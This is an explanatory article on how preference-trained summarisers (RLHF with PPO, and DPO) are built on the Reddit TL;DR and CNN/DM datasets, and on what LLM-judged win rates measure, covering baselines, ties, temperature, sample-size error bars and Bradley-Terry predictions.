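# Win rates and LLM judges in the evaluation of preference-trained summarisers

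## How summarisers are trained on preferences, and why they are scored by comparison

A language model can learn to summarise by imitating summaries that people wrote. It can also learn from people's choices between two summaries of the same text, which researchers call preference training. They usually score the trained model by comparison too. A judge reads the model's summary beside another summary of the same text and picks the better one. The model's win rate is the share of texts on which its summary is picked. The judge was at first a paid person, but since 2023 it has mostly been another language model.

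Much of the practice goes back to one OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team chose summarisation because they thought its quality was hard to measure without asking people. Later researchers reused the project's data, training steps and scoring method.

### Reddit posts and news articles

"TL;DR" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". Reddit users put it before a line or two summarising their own long post, so the site has a huge stock of texts with summaries by the people who wrote them. The raw collection has about 3 million posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts on certain subjects, including suicide, and posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That left 287,790 posts. To minimise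 the effect of length differences on judgments of quality, they then kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. In later literature, "the TL;DR dataset" means this filtered set, and its reference summaries are the ones the posters wrote.

The TL;DR dataset is narrower than its Reddit origin suggests. A single forum, r/relationships, supplies 54% of the training posts, and about two thirds of the dataset concerns relationships. A high score on TL;DR is therefore mostly evidence of how well a summariser condenses first-person accounts of relationships.

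The second test uses news articles from the CNN/DM dataset, which pairs CNN and Daily Mail stories with the bullet-point highlights printed beside them. Researchers typically join the bullets into one reference summary, as *Newsroom* (2018), a paper on another news dataset, explains. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens and summaries averaging 56. *Newsroom* found that these summaries are strongly biased toward extraction, meaning that they tend to copy their wording from the article.

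That bias makes it hard to show progress on CNN/DM, because copying does so well there. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The team therefore trained a model on Reddit posts and used the news articles to test whether the model could also summarise journalism.

### One post, three summaries

A short post from the dataset illustrates what a judge has to decide. A 20-year-old man asks r/dating_advice for tips. Tomorrow he has his first ever date, although he has had a girlfriend for three years. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, but the weather is not good enough for swimming. He is "really nervous and excited" and "a bit scared", and he does not know what to bring or what they should do.

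The poster's own TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asks what to bring and what to do. A supervised model, trained only to imitate such references, produced a summary that included "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago", mentioned the beach, and ended with the same two questions. The preference-trained model of the same size produced a summary that began "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", asked for tips on what to do and bring, and ended with "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!"

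All three summaries are acceptable. Only the reference includes the three-year relationship, but it changes "a bit scared" to "terrified". The supervised model's summary omits that this is a first date, which is central to the post. The preference-trained model's summary includes the first date and adds the bicycles, but it leaves out the girl and the festival and uses a word on thanks. The summaries are 21, 25 and 28 words long. There is no answer key for deciding which is best, though most readers could say which one they prefer.

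### From human choices to a trained model

Training starts with a model that has learned to predict text from the internet. Researchers first fine-tune it on TL;DR to predict the reference summaries token by token, which produces the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training objective does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a harmless choice among synonyms. It also rewards the model for copying the habits of both bad and good references.

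In the second step, people compare summaries. OpenAI says it used about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, not by the number of summaries they completed. For each post, the team drew summaries from several sources, including the supervised model, the model in training and the reference, and sent them to the labelers in pairs. The labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took them to mean, which brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. Then they recorded, on a 9-point scale, which summary was better and how sure they were. They judged summaries by how faithfully they conveyed the post to someone who could read nothing else. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons, which remain the usual training data for preference methods on TL;DR.

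Nobody can ask a labeler about each of the million or so summaries that a model writes in training, so the third step builds a substitute. The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. Write $y_w$ for the summary that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

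$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores one summary a point higher than another, it predicts that a labeler will choose the higher-scored summary with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler does and 1.31 if the labeler chooses the other. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, the scale has no natural zero, so the team shifted the scores to make the reference summaries average 0.

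In the fourth step the model that will do the summarising, called the policy, starts out as the supervised model and practises. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become likelier. The quantity that PPO maximises has a second term:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

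Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to summary $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the supervised model. The subtracted term penalises the policy for favouring summaries that the supervised model would rarely write. This discourages the policy from settling on one stock way of summarising, and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Far from that text, the reward model's scores become much less reliable, and a policy trained to maximise them can earn high rewards for summaries that people dislike. This is known as overoptimisation.

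Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. Their finished 1.3B policy, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had an average log ratio of 18, so the average penalty was 0.9 reward points per summary. For the 6.7B policy, this last training step alone took about 320 GPU-days.

Best-of-N sampling gets much of the benefit with no further training. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. In the 2020 experiments, labellers found PPO and best-of-N summaries similar in quality at equal average reward. The drawback is that the model must write N summaries each time someone wants one.

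Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result about the penalised reward above: the policy that maximises it gives each summary a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Read backwards, this says that the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ plus a term that depends on the post alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two summaries of the same post, and a difference is all that the reward model's loss requires. Substitution gives a loss in terms of the policy itself:

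$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Researchers can train directly on the stored human choices, without generating new summaries.

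### Why word overlap fell out of use

Before summarisers were scored by comparison, the standard metric was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two have in common. ROUGE is free to run and always gives the same score for the same texts.

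ROUGE also treats the reference as the only right answer. See, Liu and Manning give the example of a CNN story about people smugglers who offer migrants a discount for bringing more passengers. The reference summary is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". A good alternative, "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. Copying the article's first three sentences scores much better, with a ROUGE-1 of 40.34 on CNN/DM, compared with 39.53 for their best model.

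Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE directly with human judgments. They took pairs of summaries by the same model and counted how often the labeler preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score. The two agreed about 57% of the time for supervised models and about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for the preference-trained model.

That fall may be partly because two summaries by a better model are harder to tell apart. The labelers also agreed with each other less often on those pairs. But the reward model still matched the labelers' choices 62% of the time there, so the pairs did contain differences that people cared about and ROUGE did not detect. A second result is stronger evidence against ROUGE. With both kinds of model at their best settings, the preference-trained ones got slightly lower ROUGE scores on TL;DR than the supervised ones, even though labelers clearly preferred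 their summaries, so using ROUGE to choose between the training methods would have led to the wrong choice.

When the team optimized for ROUGE by choosing the highest-scoring of many samples, quality as judged by labelers peaked early and at a much lower level than with the reward models. That left human judgment as the way to evaluate summaries. The training data already consisted of people's answers about which of two summaries was better, so the team could evaluate a finished model by asking the same question about its summary and the reference summary.

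### The 2020 result, and the change of judge

In the main test, the models summarised Reddit posts that the team had held out of training, and labelers compared each summary with a reference, the post author's own summary. All models sampled at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, because the team had found this gave better summaries than more random settings. Labelers preferred the 1.3B preference-trained model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

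A much larger model trained by imitation still did worse than the summaries it imitated, while a small preference-trained model did better than them. The 6.7B preference-trained model improved on this, winning about 70% of comparisons against those summaries, or 65% after correcting for summary length. Labelers who rated summaries one at a time also scored this model above the supervised one on every dimension of quality.

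Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that preference training drew on thousands of hours of careful labeler work, whereas the supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The team could not afford to pay for an equal amount of good new summaries and train a supervised model on those. The 61% and the 43% therefore show that preference training beats imitating Reddit's own TL;DRs, but not how it would compare with imitating expert summaries.

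The result partly carried over to news. On CNN/DM, the preference-trained summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news, too short for a fair head-to-head comparison. Labelers instead rated each summary from 1 to 7. The 6.7B model averaged 5.25 without having trained on news summaries, and the reference summaries averaged 5.54.

These older figures compare models that are small by present standards with summaries that Reddit users wrote quickly for other Reddit users. They do not show that machines are generally better than people at summarising. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that crowd workers preferred human summaries to those of five current models in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

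After 2020, some researchers replaced human judges with language models. A paper that proposes a new training method typically tests it against several older ones, each at several settings, and each result needs hundreds of new comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, as a proxy for human evaluation. They prompted it to choose between the reference summary and each model's summary, sampled at temperatures from 0 to 1, and ran a smaller study with human volunteers to check its choices. DPO won about 61% of comparisons at temperature 0, and PPO at its best setting won 57%. The 61% matches the 2020 headline figure by coincidence, since both the model and the judge were different.

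Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, openly rebuilt the whole 2020 pipeline using public models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the dataset, the reward model's loss and the drift penalty, but used GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, as the judge. GPT-3.5 preferred their best 6.9B model's summaries to the references nearly 80% of the time. It is unclear how much of the gap between that figure and OpenAI's 70% comes from better training and how much from replacing trained labelers with GPT-3.5.

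Method papers still work this way in 2026. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses GPT-4 to compare its model's summaries with the original Reddit ones. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls the GPT-4 win rate a widely used metric and computes it with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, on 50 posts at a time. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) supports its new algorithm on TL;DR with a GPT-4 win rate of 68.1%, against 61.2% for DPO, 58.3% for best-of-N and 57.3% for PPO. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instructs its judge to decide which summary better covers the most important points of the forum post without irrelevant detail, which is much the same decision that OpenAI's contractors made in 2020.

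## What a win rate measures

Papers often quote a win rate as if it belonged to one model. It is an average over many comparisons, and each comparison involves a post, two summaries and a judge. The definition in *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows all the parts. Let $J(x,y,y')$ be the probability that the judge prefers the policy's summary $y$ of post $x$ to the baseline's summary $y'$. Then the win rate is

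$$W=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim b(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y,y')\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of posts, $\pi$ the policy and $b$ the baseline. In words: pick a post, let the policy summarise it, take a summary from the baseline, and find the chance that the judge picks the policy's. Then average over posts and over the summaries that each side might have written.

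$J$ is a probability because two labelers may disagree about a pair, and an LLM judge may change its answer when asked again. If the baseline is the dataset's reference summary, there is only one $y'$ per post and the innermost average drops out. Researchers can't compute $W$ exactly, so they estimate it from $n$ posts, usually with one summary from each side and one verdict per post.

### Five choices behind one percentage

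Rafailov and colleagues took DPO and PPO policies trained on Reddit posts and had them summarise CNN/DM news articles. They kept the same GPT-4 judging prompt, except that they replaced "forum post" with "news article". At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, down from about 61% and 57% on the Reddit TL;DR posts. The gap between the two methods grew from 4 points to 10. Because the reference summaries changed along with the texts, the fall in win rates does not measure how much harder news is to summarise.

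Sampling temperature matters because it helps determine which summaries the policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO still performed well at higher temperatures, while PPO could fall to the level of the untuned base model, GPT-J. Changing PPO's temperature made far more difference than switching from PPO to DPO. When they compared PPO at temperature 1 with the same model at temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred the temperature 1 summaries only 12% of the time, and people preferred them 17% of the time.

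Results differ in later papers on whether lowering the temperature raises or lowers win rates. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), which compares several methods related to DPO on TL;DR, found that lower temperatures gave higher win rates. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for DPO, but its PPO model got worse as the temperature fell, probably because PPO had trained at a temperature of 1.0. The PPO models in these experiments came from different training runs, so neither result establishes how PPO behaves in general. Still, a win rate is incomplete without its temperature, and a comparison at a single shared temperature can favour whichever method it suits.

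A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Rafailov and colleagues made GPT-4 answer A or B, and in their human study they dropped ties, which were about 1% of judgments. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023), GPT-4 could answer C if two summaries were equally good. Suppose a judge prefers the policy's summary on 50 of 100 posts and the baseline's on 20, and calls the other 30 ties. The win rate is 50% if a tie counts as no win, 65% if it counts as half a win, and 71% if researchers drop the ties.

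The choice of baseline has an obvious effect on the win rate. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references about 61% of the time, but preferred them to PPO's only 54% of the time. The judge's effect is harder to predict. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports win rates over the supervised model on TL;DR for PPO and ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, under two judges, GPT-4 and a publicly available reward model.

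| Model and method | Reward model as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, PPO | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B, ReMax | 62.7% | 71.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 63.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, ReMax | 69.6% | 67.9% |

The reward model and GPT-4 rank PPO and ReMax in opposite orders in both pairs. The gaps under GPT-4 are less than a point and could easily be due to chance, so the reversals alone are weak evidence. But ReMax's six-point lead on Llama-2-7B under the reward model disappeared under GPT-4.

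### Quality scores and rewards

A win rate depends on the baseline, so a system can win 95% of its comparisons against a terrible baseline and still write mediocre summaries. For a quality score, labelers rate each summary by itself. OpenAI's labelers rated news summaries from 1 to 7, and an average of 5.25 on that scale is meaningful without a baseline.

A reward model also scores one summary at a time, but only differences between its scores matter. The usual assumption is that such a difference determines the chance of winning:

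$$J(x,y,y')=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, treats the probability that one summary beats another as a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. It underlies both the reward model's loss and DPO's. Even where the model holds exactly, policies with very different average rewards can have nearly the same win rate. Suppose one policy beats the reference by 0.5 reward points on each of two posts, while another beats it by 4 points on one post and loses by 1 on the other. Their average margins are 0.5 and 1.5, but their expected win rates are 62.2% and 62.5%. Once a win is nearly certain, a better summary raises the average reward but barely changes the win rate.

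### Is 61% more than 57%?

A measured win rate comes from a sample of posts, and another sample would give another number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard error for a test with independent questions, each scored 0 or 1. For a win rate it is $\sqrt{W(1-W)/n}$. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. If two systems have separate samples of $n$ posts each, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For DPO's 61% and PPO's 57%, in percentage points:

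| Posts per system | Standard error of 61% | Standard error of 57% | Standard error of the gap | 4-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

To find where four points reach 1.96 standard errors, solve for $n$:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,(0.61\times0.39+0.57\times0.43)}{0.04^2}\approx 1{,}160.$$

Each system needs about 1,160 independent posts. Even that is optimistic for planning an experiment, because if the true gap is four points, the measured gap will fall below four and miss the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching the threshold requires about 2,370 posts per system.

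Rafailov and colleagues do not report how many posts they used for the 61% and the 57%. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), largely reuses the DPO set-up and code, and it evaluates everything on 256 held-out TL;DR prompts. This is only weak evidence of the original sample size. If the original sample was about that size and the two win rates came from separate samples, the standard error of the gap between them would be 4.3 points, which is more than the 4-point gap.

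Small samples are still common. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* draws 50 posts at random and repeats the draw five times. The win rate from a single draw has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The five draws together cover at most 250 different posts, which lowers the standard error to about 3 points at best.

#### Judging both systems on the same posts

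The calculation above gives each system its own posts. Usually both systems summarise the same ones, and then their results tend to go together: a careless reference is easy for both to beat and a good one is hard for both. Miller shows that this shrinks the error of the gap, because the variance of a difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

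Only posts on which exactly one system beats the reference affect the gap between DPO's and PPO's win rates. If their results were uncorrelated, this would happen on 48% of posts, and pairing them would not reduce the standard error. With a correlation of 0.5, it would happen on 24%, and the number of posts needed for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors would fall from 1,160 to about 580. At 256 posts, even that correlation would leave DPO's lead at only 1.3 standard errors. Miller recommends publishing paired standard errors and correlations, since readers cannot work them out from two percentages.

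Researchers can also generate several summaries of each post and average the verdicts. This reduces the noise from sampling summaries but not the noise from the choice of posts. In Miller's worked example, with question difficulty spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more can never cut it by more than two thirds. Five summaries of each of 200 posts therefore give a less precise estimate than one summary of each of 1,000 posts. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the figure calculated by treating all questions as independent.

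Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, although it takes less computation than resampling. Lowering it changes the system under test, and can replace noise that resampling would remove with differences between questions that resampling cannot remove. In a true/false example, going from temperature 1 to 0 tripled the minimum variance.

Evaluators have been slow to adopt these methods. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, points out that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

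These error bars also don't include variation between training runs. They are calculated for one trained DPO model and one trained PPO model, so they apply only to the comparison between those two models. Comparing the methods themselves requires several training runs of each, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend multiple random seeds for reinforcement learning in particular.

### From two win rates to a head-to-head rate

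DPO and PPO each have a win rate against the reference summaries. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for whole systems, those two win rates also predict how often DPO would beat PPO. Under the model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, and their product is 3.5, so A should beat C with probability 3.5/4.5, or 0.778.

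For DPO, the odds against the references are 0.61/0.39, or 1.564. For PPO they are 0.57/0.43, or 1.326. Dividing out the references gives

$$\frac{1.564}{1.326}\approx1.18,\qquad P(\text{DPO beats PPO})=\frac{1.18}{1+1.18}\approx 54\%.$$

Rafailov and colleagues measured this rate directly for their human study. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time, exactly as predicted, and people preferred it 58% of the time. The match is limited evidence for the prediction, because the direct comparison sampled from DPO at temperature 0.25 and the prediction used temperature 0. The comparison also used only 150 pairs of summaries, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so a true rate anywhere from 46% to 62% could have produced GPT-4's figure.

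The Bradley-Terry model can also hold exactly on every post and still fail for the averages. Suppose half the posts have bad references, which DPO beats 99% of the time and PPO 90%. The other half have good references, which DPO beats 23% of the time and PPO 24%. The averages are 61% and 57%, as before. On the posts with bad references, DPO's odds against PPO are 99 to 9, so DPO wins 92% of the direct comparisons, and on the rest it wins 49%. The head-to-head rate is then 70%, far above the 54% that the model predicts from the averages. The averages obscure DPO's advantage on the posts with bad references because both systems' win rates against those references are already close to 100%.

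### Three systems in a circle

The prediction can fail even more badly. For example, summariser A might always include the poster's question, B might be the briefest, and C might best convey the poster's feelings. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of post, and the judge ranks the summarisers A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. The judge is perfectly consistent on every post, but A beats B on two thirds of posts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds.

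If C is the baseline instead, B scores 67% and A scores 33%. B looks much better, and the Bradley-Terry calculation predicts that A will beat B 20% of the time, but A actually beats B 67% of the time. No single quality score can represent these three systems, and the choice of baseline determines which of the other two ranks higher.

LLM judges can also have circular preferences within a single item, preferring one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for chatbots, so their rates may not carry over to summaries. GPT-4-Turbo showed this kind of inconsistency on about 4% of instructions when the three models that wrote the answers differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar.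 GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21 to 23%, whatever the difference in strength. The order in which the judge saw the answers was part of the cause, but GPT-4-Turbo was also inconsistent on instructions where order had not affected its preferences.

Averaging removed most of this inconsistency. Across 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no circles between whole systems when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders, and only rare ones when it judged each pair once in a random order. Smaller inconsistencies remained. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the win rates were fully consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%, a four-point difference as large as the gap between DPO and PPO.

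Errors of that size can change the ranking of close competitors. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. They propose comparing every model with every other and fitting one Bradley-Terry score per model to all the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbots, from 95.0% to 96.4%. For a paper with two or three new summarisers, it takes less work to compare them with each other directly, instead of inferring the result from their win rates against a common reference.

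### How often and by how much

A win rate measures how often a summariser beats a baseline, but not by how much. A summariser that was slightly better than the baseline on 70% of posts and got the story badly wrong on the other 30% would still have a win rate of 70%. Another could reach 100% through trivial improvements, such as a neater turn of phrase in each summary.

Suppose a slight difference in quality is 0.2 reward points, a bad error is 3 points and a neater phrase is 0.1. One judge always picks the summary with the higher reward. A second judge sometimes picks the one with the lower reward, and does so more often when the rewards are close, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

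| Summariser | Average reward margin | Win rate, decisive judge | Win rate, wavering judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | −0.76 | 70% | 40% |
| Polished | +0.10 | 100% | 52% |

With the decisive judge, the careless summariser has a win rate that most papers would report as their main result, although it gives three readers in ten a false account. The polished summariser has a perfect win rate for an improvement that few would notice. With the wavering judge, both figures are much closer to what common sense would suggest. A win rate therefore carries some information about the size of an improvement, but only through the judge's uncertainty on close calls. A pool of human labelers provides this uncertainty when they disagree more about near-equal summaries. An LLM judge that gives the same answer each time it sees a pair counts even the slightest preference as a full win.

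Rafailov and colleagues print some of GPT-4's verdicts, and one shows how slight a win can be. A poster on r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, asks whether a pasta with about half the usual calories is too good to be true. The PPO summary begins with the poster wanting to lose weight. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summary because it did not assume "the need for weight loss", although that was a safe assumption on a weight-loss forum. The same paper prints summaries from a failed training method that repeat the word "when" dozens of times. A win against one of those would count as much in the win rate as the win on the pasta post.

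### The case for the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue, with a proof, that the win rate is the right measure for models trained on preferences. They start from preference data, in which each example has a post, two summaries from known sources, and a label for the preferred summary. They then require any score for a policy to meet two conditions.

One requirement is that if there is only one post, and each side can write only one summary, a higher chance of being preferred must mean a higher score. Otherwise, the score can reward a policy for writing the summary that people reject. The other requirement is that if a policy behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of model 1's plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of posts and of baselines. Otherwise, the score gives weight to summaries that the policy seldom writes, or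 to posts and baselines that nobody chose.

The only scores that meet both requirements have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[h\big(J(x,y,y')\big)\big]$$

for some strictly increasing function $h$. With $h(J)=J$ this is the ordinary win rate. Accuracy at ranking stored pairs of summaries, a common alternative, fails the mixture rule, because the policy might never write those summaries. Average reward passes if the Bradley-Terry model is true: it is then the version in which $h$ converts probabilities into log-odds, apart from a constant.

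DPO's loss is not a win rate of any form, so a lower loss does not guarantee more wins. A training step can improve the ranking of the stored pairs while making the policy more likely to write a bad summary that none of the pairs contains. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of loss. PPO's objective is a win rate in log-odds form with a penalty added, which should give it the advantage. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments on chatbot data, however, reinforcement learning fell well short of what the theory predicts, and how well the optimisation went mattered more than which version of the objective they used. DPO's lead on TL;DR, if real, may also reflect easier training.

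They also derive how much a model gains from imitating the preferred outputs among pairs of its own. If it imitates them perfectly, its win rate against the original model is 50% plus twice the variance, within each post, of the original outputs' chances of being preferred. For example, if half of a model's summaries would win 70% of the time against its typical output and the other half 30%, the variance is 0.04 and the new win rate is 58%. A model whose summaries are all about equally good gains almost nothing. This may be why Rafailov and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned their supervised model on the preferred summaries alone.

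The proof is a weaker answer to the objection that a win rate ignores the size of differences. It leaves the choice of $h$ open, and that choice can change how large a difference appears. The two policies with average margins of 0.5 and 1.5 reward points score almost the same on the ordinary win rate but very differently on the log-odds version. No choice of $h$ helps if everyone agrees about a trivial improvement, because $J$ is then close to 1, as it is for a large improvement. The probability of preference indicates the size of a difference only if people's agreement grows with the difference in quality, an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model that the proof does not establish.

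Zhang and Ranganath's claim is about what preference labels alone can support, and a label of "better" doesn't record how much better. But people can report the strength of a preference if asked. OpenAI's labelers did so on a 9-point scale, though the reward model's loss uses only which summary they chose. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds a term to DPO's loss that depends on how strongly one response is preferred to the other. This version significantly outperformed ordinary DPO on several tasks, especially with few preference pairs, which is evidence that strength of preference contains information worth training on. A win rate built from one-or-the-other verdicts leaves that information out of the evaluation too.

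## What the model is compared with: human references, supervised models and rival models

The same summariser can have a win rate of 50%, 73% or 80%, depending on its baseline. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could replace the people who supply preference data. They trained two policies on Reddit posts, one by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the other by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The first learned from people's choices between summaries, and the second from the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. Both policies started from the same supervised model, a small version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned on the TL;DR dataset. People then ranked the summaries of held-out posts from best to worst, without ties, and the team converted the rankings into win rates.

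| Baseline | RLAIF policy | RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit reference summaries | 79% | 80% |
| Supervised model | 71% | 73% |
| The other policy | 50% | 50% |

The win rates in the top row include some progress that came before preference training, so AI feedback accounts for only part of the RLAIF policy's 79% win rate against the references. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the policy's odds against the references (79/21) by its odds against the supervised model (71/29) gives the supervised model odds of about 1.5 against the references, or a win rate of roughly 60%. The RLHF figures give almost the same result. This supervised model was therefore probably ahead of the references already, whereas OpenAI's 2020 supervised model beat them only 43% of the time.

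### What each baseline is good for

A comparison with the human references tests whether readers prefer the model's summary to the one that came with the post. The references are fixed texts that any laboratory can download, so different papers can use the same baseline. They are also the only one of the three baselines written by people, although the result then depends on who wrote them and why.

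The supervised model is the better baseline for measuring what preference training adds, because the policy started out as a copy of it. But each team trains its own supervised model, and a weak one makes preference training look more effective. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study, people preferred PPO's summaries to the supervised model's 57% of the time. Lee and colleagues' RLHF policy beat its own supervised model 73% of the time. This difference doesn't show that Lee's training worked better, because the teams used different base models, algorithms and judges, and the 57% comes from only 122 responses.

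The supervised baseline also inherits any faults in the references, since it learned to write by imitating them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) shows that even five references can make summaries less faithful. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote faithful one-sentence summaries of BBC articles 97% of the time when given only an instruction, but 77% of the time when its prompt included five reference summaries as examples. A preference-trained policy that beats a model fine-tuned on such references may do so mostly because it has stopped reproducing their faults.

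A direct comparison is the most useful way to choose between two methods. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether AI labels work as well as human ones, and the 50% win rate in their direct comparison answers that for this task. They also tested two variants with a small PaLM 2 model as the labeler. One trained a reward model on the labeler's choices and beat the supervised model 68% of the time, while the other used the labeler's scores directly as the reward and won 74% of the time. Those win rates predict that the second variant would beat the first 57% of the time, and people preferred it 60% of the time. But a head-to-head result doesn't show whether either system is good, since two bad summarisers can also split their comparisons evenly.

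### The trouble with news references

Human references can be a weak standard of comparison, as they are on CNN/DM. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave the reference summaries an average score of 5.54 out of 7, lower than the 6.23 they gave lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article.

Lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer than the references, at 475 characters against 314, and longer summaries tended to score higher for coverage. To allow for this, the team fitted a line to the lead-3 scores, which rose by 0.34 points for every 100 extra characters. At that rate, cutting lead-3 by 161 characters would lower its score by about 0.55 points to 5.68, still slightly above the references. The references' scores rose more slowly, by 0.14 points per 100 characters, so lengthening them to 475 characters would raise their score only to 5.77, which is 0.46 points below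 lead-3's unadjusted score.

The researchers suspected a labeling error and read a sample of the judgments themselves. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had preferred lead-3 by 3 points or more. Leaving out those 20 would have improved the references' relative score by about half a point, which was most of the gap. The labelers' explanations made sense. Thirteen of the 20 references omitted one of the article's key points, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

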